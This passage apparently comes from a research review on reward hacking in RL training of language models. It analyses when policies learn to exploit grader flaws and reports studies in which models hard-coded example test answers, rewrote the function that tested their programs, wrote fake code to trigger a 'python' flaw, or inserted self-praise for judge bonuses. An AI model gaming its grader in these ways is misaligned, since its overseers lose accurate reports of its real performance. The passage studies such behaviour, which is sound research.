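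Softmax policy gradient eventually converges to the behaviour with the highest reward if gradients are exact and each behaviour has a separate logit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t steps the mean reward is within 5/(t × c²) of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability that the best behaviour has had so far. If c is 0.1, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 after 5,000 steps. If c is 1 in 10,000, the same guarantee requires 5 billion steps. The bound is a worst case and real convergence may be much faster, but a proof of eventual convergence is weak evidence that a policy will find a given flaw in a run of 500 steps. Even a policy that converges may not exploit every flaw, because once its outputs all earn full reward, exploiting another flaw cannot increase its reward.

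### The trigger has to beat the policy's other answers

The bracketed term in the formula shrinks when the flaw is unreliable or when the policy's other answers improve. Suppose the flaw works only half the time and the grader otherwise scores the answer correctly. The average reward for outputs with the trigger then depends on how the trigger affects accuracy. A stock opening phrase leaves accuracy at 20%, so the average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the trigger instead replaces the work needed to answer correctly, the answer is always wrong and the average reward is only 0.5. The table gives the gradient on the trigger's logit when 10% of outputs contain the trigger.

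| How the flaw works | Other answers 20% correct | Other answers 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always fires | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Fires half the time; trigger leaves accuracy unchanged | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
| Fires half the time; trigger makes the answer wrong | 0.027 | −0.036 |

In the bottom row the gradient changes sign, so a weak policy gains from using the trigger and a strong one loses. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with an arithmetic grader that passed any output containing the word "python". When the word always earned reward, their policies learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When it earned reward half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct grader. When it earned reward 80% of the time, one policy began to collapse and then started to recover after about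 100 steps, but it never became as good as it would have with a correct grader.

A trigger that the policy learns slowly therefore brings less advantage as the policy gets better at the task. With a correct grader, these policies went from about 20% correct to 90% within the 500 steps. In a group of four, an output with the trigger is compared with three others. At 20% accuracy, all three fail in 51% of groups, which gives the trigger the largest possible advantage. At 90%, all three pass in 73% of groups, and the trigger gains nothing.

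Wu and Tang (2026) tested this competition directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They studied language models that solved problems legitimately for a time and then went back to hacking, and they limited how many correct outputs could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the two models they tested returned to hacking sooner. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems, still did.

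A flaw that always pays earns no more than a correct answer, which raises the question of which of the two grows faster. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They call the accepted wrong answers hacks, and write q for their share of all accepted outputs. For each group of outputs, correct (G), hacked (H) and rejected (N), let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the group fastest. Under exact gradient ascent on the reward, q grows if and only if

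(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks reinforce themselves.

If the three groups have separate logits, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so q grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted outputs. A policy that was right 20% of the time and hacked 5% of the time would then become mostly correct. Yet the "python" runs show that hacks can take over from a much smaller share, probably partly because a language model has no single logit for "correct". Each problem needs its own answer, whereas a trigger can be the same word every time, so what the policy learns about the trigger on one prompt transfers fully to the next. The simple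 softmax calculation depends on listing the right behaviours, and the network's parameters determine what counts as one behaviour. Mei and Osband similarly warn that their own method's guarantees can fail when different situations share parameters.

### Four requirements for learning a flaw

Training can make a policy exploit a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces the trigger, outputs with the trigger receive more reward than the alternatives, and the policy can reproduce the trigger reliably. If the flaw holds only on some prompts, the policy must also either represent which prompts those are or lose no reward by using the trigger on every prompt.

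A policy can fail to produce even a trigger as simple as a single word. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, so it never triggered the flaw, and it improved as it would have with a correct grader.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows that sampling affects how soon a policy learns to hack but does not fully determine it. In its 325 training runs, small Qwen3 models solved programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its program. In the other, the prompt showed example tests, and a program could pass by returning memorised answers to them. Generating more outputs per prompt could reduce the number of training steps before half the outputs were hacks, presumably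 because the policy came across the hack sooner. But policies that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point earlier, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Training on easy problems first also tended to make policies reach it sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks the policy has discovered.

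They built a simulator using a similar softmax to the one above, with three behaviours for each prompt (correct, hacking and other), and fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulator then predicted the median time at which hacking took over in eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error was 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. This is good evidence that a softmax of this kind can describe real training. However, the simulator was fitted to runs in which policies had access to the same loophole, so it forecasts when a known flaw will take over, but not which of several untested flaws will.

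Triggering a grader flaw repeatedly is harder than triggering it once. In the runs with visible example tests, many outputs that passed only those tests were ordinary wrong programs. Programs that plainly hard-coded the examples were much rarer, yet they eventually dominated. For a problem about colouring a grid, one such program returned three stored answers and zero for every other input. Hard-coding probably won out because copying the expected outputs from the prompt works every time, whereas a faulty program that happens to pass gives the policy no method for passing again. Similarly, most of the length flaws that Egashira and colleagues planted did little damage because a policy can't easily aim for a narrow range of lengths, so rewarding one success doesn't make the next much more likely.

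If a flaw holds on only a share s of prompts, and the policy is correct a share a of the time without the trigger, then using a trigger that does not harm the answer on every prompt raises the mean reward by s(1 − a). With s at 10% and a at 20%, the gain is 0.08. If the trigger makes the answer wrong, using it on every prompt earns only s, which is 0.10 instead of 0.20, and training will discourage it. A policy that used this harmful trigger only where the flaw holds would earn 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. To do so, it must detect from the prompt whether the flaw applies. The supervised research on availability applies almost unchanged to this detection, because the property the policy must detect is in the input.

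Such distinctions may be hard for a policy to learn, because hacking spreads between prompts. The simulator by Deng and colleagues models how strongly rewarding a hack on one prompt increases hacking on others, and some prompts had much more influence than others. Both of their loopholes were available on every problem, so this spread never lowered the policy's reward. If a flaw were present on only a tenth of prompts, a trigger that lowers reward where the flaw is absent would also spread to the other prompts, and the lost reward there could suppress the trigger everywhere. None of their runs tests this case.

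### The recap, the arbitrary set and the expert gap

The recap flaw in the imagined grader meets all four requirements: recaps are common, they are easy to repeat, they never make an answer worse, and most of the policy's other answers to difficult questions fail. The incentive to recap would fade only if the policy became good enough that nearly all its answers passed without one.

The arbitrary set meets the first two requirements, because 5% of the policy's bad answers already belong to it and they score higher than the other bad ones. It fails the reproduction requirement because the policy is very unlikely to write the same answer again. If an answer has 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the policy gave each one a probability of 0.8, the probability of writing exactly that answer again is 0.8³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁹.

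The exception is a grader whose verdict depends only on the text of the answer, because a single passing text would then earn reward on every question. If a policy often gives the same short reply, such as "I cannot determine this", that exact reply has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If it passes, training could reinforce it like any other trigger. A grader whose verdict depended on both the prompt and the answer would not have this weakness.

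The expert gap meets the first requirement only if the policy is strong enough to write arguments with a single subtle fault. These arguments outscore its cruder failures, though not its correct answers. The gap has to be different for each question, but the policy can reuse a habit, such as stating the hardest step with confidence instead of proving it, and need not predict where experts would object. Leakage in the sense of Moya and colleagues is plausible here, because learning to write careful arguments could increase the number of nearly correct ones faster than correct ones.

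### How far the analogy with supervised shortcuts holds

A policy should first learn features that correlate with reward and are easy for the network to compute, for the same reason that supervised networks learn shared patterns before random labels. In reinforcement learning, however, a feature must also appear often enough in the policy's outputs, and its correlation with true reward matters too. Researchers can measure the effect of that correlation by planting flaws in the grader.

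Crowding out also occurs in learning from reward. A classifier that is already confident because of an easy cue gets little gradient for learning a harder one. Likewise, once a flaw makes every answer in a group pass, all the advantages are zero. Egashira and colleagues observed this with a grader that accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, the grader was passing almost every answer, and improvement stalled. An easy flaw can therefore keep a policy from finding a harder one, much as the digit kept image networks from learning to recognise the vehicle.

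Some loopholes are very close to supervised shortcuts. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) distinguish flaws in the grader from loopholes in the prompt and loopholes that arise when there are few possible answers. They created a prompt loophole by disguising the correct answer to a mathematics problem as a problem number, so the policy, like a classifier, had a visible cue and only needed to copy it. Hacking exceeded 90% by around step 20. They tested for it much as researchers test for supervised shortcuts, by replacing the hint with a wrong answer and checking whether the policy still solved the problem. With multiple-choice questions, a policy can earn reward by always guessing the most common choice, a shortcut in the labels that works even if the grader makes no mistakes.

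The analogy is weaker for flaws in the grader itself because the training data change with the policy. In a supervised experiment, a cue that is right 95% of the time stays that accurate throughout training. But a trigger becomes more common as the policy learns it, which speeds up the learning. Moya and colleagues show this feedback in the term that grows with q. They add that the other quantities also change during training, so continued growth is not certain. A trigger can also become less common, for example when better answers remove the reason to use it. An audit of a fixed set of outputs can miss both changes.

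A policy can also miss a simple flaw because its exploration doesn't reach it, as the missing word "python" showed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a related pattern. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. They often played several games, and lost some, before using this exploit. Once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The models learned in context, without changes to their parameters, so this result doesn't measure how reward affects a policy. But the exploit was the same in every game, so its simplicity didn't determine when the models found it.

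A policy that reasons about its task can sometimes deduce a grader flaw from the prompt, so it may not need to find the flaw by chance. On problems that contain a clue to the flaw, outputs that trigger it may then be common from the start of training, even if the policy has never earned reward for them.

### Papers that call reward hacking shortcut learning

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) make the comparison explicitly in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, but they apply it to the grader. Their grader is a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred responses tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to reward length or flattery. This is shortcut learning in the strict sense, because the reward model is a supervised network trained on fixed labels.

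PRISM adds two terms to the usual training loss. One adjusts for how similar the two responses in a pair are in features such as length, vocabulary and sycophancy. The other penalises correlation between these features and the reward across a batch. The features also include creativity and helpfulness, which GPT-4o scores, although these are closer to qualities that should raise the reward than to shortcuts.

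PRISM's scores had close to zero correlation with the features it targeted, which were length, tone and sycophancy. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and to some extent with the other two. PRISM averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best rival method. It also had the highest average on a harder test, RM-Bench, at 71.0%. On RM-Bench's hardest level, though, it scored 46.9%, and five of the twelve other models did better.

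There is less evidence about policies. Ye and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of eight responses, and to label pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on such pairs. Both methods led to more wins against GPT-4, with responses of moderate length. But picking the best of eight does not change the policy, and a trigger that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses would appear in fewer than one in a thousand sets of eight. Neither test lets a policy repeatedly generate outputs, receive rewards and gradually learn a flaw that nobody listed. The results show that researchers can remove known shortcuts from a reward model, but not which of the remaining flaws a policy would learn.

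The survey by Wang and colleagues takes a broader view, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A grader reduces many qualities of an answer to one score, so answers of very different quality can receive the same reward. The survey calls superficial features that still influence the score after this compression, such as length, survivor features. It claims that policies exploit these features first because they are easy to produce. It adds that policies and graders adapt to each other and can settle on shared blind spots. This can happen only if developers update the grader.

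The survey supports parts of this account by citing other researchers' experiments, such as work by Singhal and colleagues in which longer responses accounted for much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. But it doesn't measure how much effort each feature takes to produce and then test whether policies learn the ones that take less effort first. The policy gradient also has no term for effort, unless the reward includes a penalty for effort or length. A feature that is easy to produce has an advantage only if the policy already produces it often, or if a few updates can make it appear reliably. For example, "python" is easy to write, but the instruction-trained model never wrote it.

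Other papers use the word "shortcut" without testing the comparison. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as the exploitation of shortcuts. They measured the direction of parameter updates, which changed much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Keeping updates close to the directions of a clean run delayed the hacking. These results may help to detect or slow hacking, but they don't show whether the features that policies exploited were simpler than those they ignored.

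*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It conjectures that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages this, since a guess sometimes earns reward and giving up never does. The paper says it does not claim causality and names a controlled training experiment as the next step. Its argument shows at most that guessing earns more reward than giving up, which is the second of the four requirements.

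## Training runs with a flaw planted in the grader

Ordinary graders have unknown flaws, so after a training run nobody can list the ones the policy failed to exploit. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a grader they trust. They then know what triggers the flaw, can record each output's true reward alongside its training reward, and can change only the flaw between runs. Egashira and colleagues did this with arithmetic, where a program can check every answer. A second group did it with open-ended writing, which a language model judged. Both groups looked for a property of the flaw, measurable at or near the start of training, that predicts how the policy will respond to it.

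### One task, many faulty graders

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The policy never saw a problem twice, so memorising answers could not help it.

After training, each policy attempted 500 fresh problems. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single answers that were correct, for some of the graders. Before training, pass@1 was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

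| What the grader gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three kinds. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of the run with a correct grader but ends up close to it, as happened under most of the random errors. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then levels off too low, as with "Certainly" and the near misses. In a collapse, the true reward falls, as with "python".

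The two trigger words led to different behaviour. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened its answer with the word and then did the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every output began that way, nearly every output passed, so training no longer pushed the policy to improve. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote code for the sum above instead of working it out. It had no interpreter to run the code, so it invented an output of −33.054, where the right answer is 79.637.

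Egashira and colleagues also scored repeated attempts, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 answers was right. By this measure, the "Certainly" policy trained from Qwen solved 90.0% of problems, against 91.0% for the policy trained with a correct grader, so it could still solve them, but not reliably. The "python" policy solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% for the untrained model.

A grader with a low error rate can still harm the policy. In one pair of experiments, one grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and the other accepted them on only one side, in an interval half as wide. The one-sided grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it steadily pushes the policy to overestimate or to underestimate, whereas a two-sided interval does not push it in either direction.

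These patterns were stable across three random seeds and broadly similar with two other training algorithms. They also appeared in OLMo3-32B, which Egashira and colleagues trained for 250 steps.

### How often a phrase appears, and whether it goes with right answers

"Certainly" and "python" suggested a hypothesis: the damage depends on whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger helps or hurts the task. To test it, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

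C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the outputs yᵢ in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage that output yᵢ would have if a correct grader scored its group. Suppose each group has four outputs and one is right. The right output then has a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If a trigger phrase appears in three outputs and one of them is right, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.19. This is positive because one in three outputs with the phrase is right, compared with one in four overall.

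They then looked for three-word phrases to use as triggers. In each training run, the grader would accept any output that contained that run's phrase. From 10,240 outputs of the untrained model, they kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs and contained only letters. Of the 149 that remained, 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 a negative one. They trained OLMo once with each of the 30 and once with each of a random quarter of the 119, for up to 300 steps per run.

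| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Ordinary correct working, without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Mostly correct working with the phrase in the first step |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Mostly correct working with the phrase at each addition |
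| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | The prompt's instructions, over and over, with no answer |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and rarer ones had no lasting effect. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and cause a plateau whether they were frequent or rare, because they became more common along with correct answers.

The four examples do not fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of this result, which is that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. "Reason step by" has the most negative product and the worst result, but "let me verify" has the next most negative product and the best result. The two properties have to be kept separate because conditional advantage indicates what will happen to accuracy if a phrase spreads, while both together indicate whether it will spread.

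"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, so doubling how often the phrase appears seems to have turned a harmless flaw into a disastrous one. The softmax calculation suggests why the change could be so abrupt. An output earns full reward if it contains the trigger or a correct answer, so whichever is more common at first gains faster. About 16% of OLMo's answers were right at the start, which is far above the frequency of a phrase in 5.9% of outputs but close to that of one in 12.8%. A phrase that tends to come with right answers does not have to gain faster than they do, since it becomes more common as they do.

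However, the prompt asks the model to "reason step by step" but does not contain "let me verify", so the policy could copy only the first trigger from its instructions, and it learned to do so. Part of the difference in outcome may therefore come from how easily the policy could repeat each phrase, which neither of the two measures accounts for.

The experiment also covers a narrow range of frequencies. Its "rare" triggers appear in about one output in 20, so the results cannot show what happens to a trigger that appears once in 1,000 or 10,000 outputs. Egashira and colleagues chose three-word phrases partly because single tokens gave a less consistent trend. They present the runs as a scatter plot and do not report how often a rule based on the two measures would have predicted the outcome correctly. Still, they formed the hypothesis on two words and then tested it on about 60 phrases that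 they had not picked for their expected effect. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to a few runs afterwards.

### Flaws that policies did not exploit

Planted flaws are most informative when policies ignore them, because ordinary training runs leave no record of ignored flaws. A flaw that made the grader accept the word "python" became harmless when it fired only half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so for the same starting policy it is the same whether the flaw fires always or half the time. It therefore cannot explain why training collapsed only when the flaw always fired.

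The training reward explains the difference better. This trigger makes the answer wrong, so using it no longer raises the policy's average reward once its other answers are right more often than the flaw takes effect.

The same experiments showed a milder version of this result for plateaus. The policies' final accuracy improved when the flaws for "Certainly" and for near misses fired less often.

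Most of the length flaws did little damage for a different reason, which is that a policy can't easily write to a particular length. Initial frequency and conditional advantage would not have revealed this, since both describe the outputs a policy already writes and not its control over their length.

The same flaw can affect different starting policies differently. With the "Certainly" flaw, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the instruction-trained model that never wrote "python", levelled off much lower than the base models. Egashira and colleagues think this model could already answer correctly without the word, so the word had little connection with being right. Accepting near misses caused a plateau in the base models but a collapse in the instruction-trained model at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. This is probably because the instruction-trained model's wrong answers were often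 close to the right number from the start.

Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed grader and a correct one. Using the correct grader at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at one step in two. In most of these runs, the policies still learned to include the trigger nearly every time, together with correct reasoning. The correct grader did not penalize the word "Certainly", so training did not discourage the policy from using it.

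### Right answers that the grader rejects

Egashira and colleagues also tested how well policies learn to avoid systematic false negatives. One grader rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula, which policies trained with a correct grader often use. Both policies stopped using the marker and lost almost no accuracy, with a pass@1 of 85.2 for Qwen and 93.0 for OLMo.

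In the reverse experiment, the grader rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. Qwen again lost almost nothing, scoring 85.1, but OLMo reached only 84.6. OLMo's score dropped more when it had to learn to include the marker than when it had to learn to leave it out.

In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Both policies wrote in English at first, so the grader rejected almost all of their correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to exploit a second flaw by inserting repeated English words that caused the detector to misclassify its answers. For both policies, the false-negative rate fell quickly and accuracy then rose, though later than with a correct grader.

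This escape is possible only if the policy sometimes writes an alternative that the grader accepts. If the grader rejects every answer to questions from one subject, no such alternative exists, so training on that subject cannot help.

False negatives can also change which false positives a policy finds. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the flaw for "Certainly", and gave no reward to outputs that met both conditions. Qwen switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly", which meant its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same grader. A flaw's effect can depend on the grader's other flaws because one flaw can change how often the policy writes the trigger for another.

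### Adding a known bias to a language-model judge

Sums have one right answer, but much of what people ask language models to do has none. Developers then often use a language model to score the answer against a rubric, which is a list of things that a good answer should do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which such a judge has one known bias. The policy's reward is

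J_biased = J_clean + α × b

where J_clean is the score of an ordinary judge. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The number α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

The clean score stands in for the true reward. It comes from a language model judge, which has its own biases, so two of the researchers scored a sample of outputs by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

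Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias favoured certain words, the tone bias favoured blessings and similar warm phrases, the self-praise bias favoured statements that the answer was good, and the format bias favoured a fixed three-part structure. They trained with each bias on prompts from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and from HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

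With the arithmetic grader, a correct answer already earned the maximum reward, so a policy that was nearly always right had little to gain from a trigger. CHERRL adds the bonus to the clean score, so even an excellent answer earns more with the favoured feature than without it. The incentive to find the bias therefore does not shrink as the policy improves.

Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities at each training step to determine when exploitation began. The first was the average gap between the biased and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs earned the bonus. The second was the share of the highest-scoring outputs that showed the feature. They smoothed both quantities over five steps and found the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset, with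 the earliest and latest results as its range.

### When policies found each bias

Wang and colleagues expected policies to find a bias sooner if its feature tended to occur in successful answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

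B means the answer shows the favoured feature, and T means the answer succeeds. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successes and failures. If the feature appears in 6% of successes and 10% of failures, the ratio is 0.57.

| Prompts | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
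| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not reported | Never exploited |
| HealthBench | Format | Not reported | Never exploited |

Policies generally found biases with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but the Spearman rank correlation calculated from their six pairs of figures is −0.83. Within each collection of prompts, the order is exactly as they predicted. With only six runs, this is weak evidence, because randomly shuffling the onset steps would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time.

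Their check with other bonus sizes weakens it further. They repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The policy always found the lexical bias much earlier, so if the relation held, the lexical bias would always have the higher odds ratio. Its ratio was lower at both sizes: 0.79 against 0.88 for format at a bonus of 0.3, and 0.87 against 0.95 at 1.0. When they used only the first 30 steps, the lexical bias had the lower ratio at all three bonus sizes. They nevertheless state that the relation held throughout. The odds ratio may distinguish self-praise from the other biases, but it does not reliably order the others.

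Differences between prompts can also affect the odds ratio, because it pools answers to all prompts, whereas conditional advantage compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the answers are to easy prompts, where 80% succeed, and half are to hard prompts, where 20% do. The policy praises itself in 5% of answers to easy prompts and 15% of answers to hard ones, whether or not the answer succeeds. Self-praise then appears in 7% of successes and 13% of failures, which gives an odds ratio of 0.50, close to the values that Wang and colleagues found for self-praise. But among answers to the same prompt, self-praise would be unrelated to success, so its conditional advantage would be about zero.

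A further weakness is that the 60-step window is part of the biased training run. The policy began to exploit the tone bias on HealthBench at step 68, so it was probably already learning the habit by the end of the window. Predicting exploitation before training would require measuring the starting policy instead.

The self-praise bias, which had a low odds ratio, was indeed the most harmful. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with the clean score. It scored 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias, and 27.3 with either the lexical or the format bias. On HealthBench, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean score but fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. It was 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias. Similarly, in arithmetic, triggers that went with wrong answers did the most damage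 if they spread.

The self-praise results also support the view that policies learn some flaws late rather than never. In the arithmetic runs, infrequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared within 300 steps. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 300, both self-praise biases would have looked equally harmless. The comparison isn't exact, because the lasting bonus in CHERRL gives a policy more incentive to keep exploring.

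### Whether the policy can produce the favoured feature

The odds ratio is meant to predict when a policy finds a bias, not how fast it then exploits it. Once exploitation began, the favoured feature spread quickly in five of the six runs, all except the one with the format bias. Wang and colleagues suspected that the format was harder for the policy to write, so they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

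Wang and colleagues also compared the speed of exploitation across bonus sizes. The three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. They conclude that the difficulty of writing the structure, not the size of the reward, limited the format bias.

Part of this result could come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all the answers to a prompt have the same clean score, this division cancels the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 1.0. Clean scores usually differ somewhat, so a bigger bonus has more effect. This seems to have happened with the lexical bias, which reached 20% of outputs at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest.

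It is also unclear why a policy that can write the structure in 66% of attempts struggled to get from 20% to 30%. Perhaps many VerInstruct prompts ask for a format of their own, and three fixed parts would break those instructions and lower the clean score. Whether the policy couldn't write the structure or lost reward by writing it matters for prediction, but one unusual run is not enough to tell which happened.

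The two biases that policies never exploited show that being able to produce a feature on request is not enough for a policy to learn to exploit it. Qwen3-4B could write in the favoured tone nearly every time when asked. Tone was the first bias it exploited on HealthBench, at step 68, but it never exploited tone on VerInstruct. A kind or reassuring ending suits an answer to a worried patient but is odd in a task with strict instructions. Wang and colleagues think both biases went unexploited because the features were rare with those prompts, and expect that much longer training would have led to exploitation. They don't report how often the features appeared or extend the runs, so this is a conjecture. If rarity is the explanation, the case matches that of the instruction-trained model and "python", where the policy could have produced the trigger but didn't do so unasked.

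### What the measures have in common with predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues explain cue choice in supervised networks by predictivity and availability. For a planted flaw, predictivity corresponds most closely to how reliably the trigger earns reward. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" flaw fire less often, the policy turned to doing the sum, which was harder but more reliable, as supervised experiments would suggest.

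Conditional advantage and the odds ratio both measure how a trigger relates to the true reward, so they more closely resemble the correlation between the shortcut and the core feature. That correlation matters more in reinforcement learning, where a phrase that tends to accompany correct answers becomes more common as they do.

Availability has at least two parts: how often the policy already writes the trigger, and how well it can write the trigger on purpose. The arithmetic experiments measured frequency and the CHERRL experiments measured how well the policy wrote the trigger when asked, but neither measured both for the same flaws. The failures suggest that a prediction needs both measurements. Length intervals were hard to hit on purpose, and the tone bias on VerInstruct was apparently easy to satisfy but too rare.

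These runs don't test simplicity bias directly, because a phrase can be common for reasons other than simplicity, such as being common in the model's training text or appearing in the prompt. The three-word triggers were all about equally simple as patterns, yet the final true reward ranged from 0.02 to 0.89, which shows that frequency and conditional advantage matter when simplicity barely varies. Isolating simplicity would require comparing triggers that differ in complexity but are equally frequent and equally related to success. For example, a grader could accept any answer with an even number of commas. About half of all outputs might contain that trigger from the start, but the policy would have to count commas to produce it reliably. The length intervals come closest to such a test, and they were indeed hard to exploit, but their frequencies were not matched to those of the phrases.

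Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come somewhat closer to separating the two. They trained a policy against language-model judges that wrongly accept certain strings, and compared how well several scores predicted which strings the policy would exploit. A string's starting frequency multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it had an AUROC of 0.974. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited string above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Replacing frequency with average likelihood per token, which favours short, repetitive strings, lowered the AUROC to 0.543. Likelihood per token is only a rough measure of simplicity, but strings made of predictable tokens were evidently no more likely to be exploited unless the policy actually wrote them.

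The evidence from planted flaws also covers few kinds of trigger and few models. The researchers chose most triggers because they were easy to detect, and nearly all of them are words, phrases or layouts. Only the near misses in arithmetic resemble the expert gap in the imagined grader, where a bad answer passes because its content is almost right. The policies had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, except in the one repetition with OLMo3-32B. CHERRL reports one run for each combination of bias, prompt set and bonus size.

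## What policies did with the flaws of real graders

Researchers who plant a flaw in a grader also choose its trigger, and they tend to choose one that a program can count. Graders in ordinary use have flaws that nobody chose, so they provide a messier but fairer test of the shortcut prediction. Most reports of such flaws start from a training run that went wrong, so they leave out flaws that did no harm. One study measured a grader's mistakes before training, tracked them throughout, and found that the policies did not learn to exploit them.

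### Weak tests that did little harm

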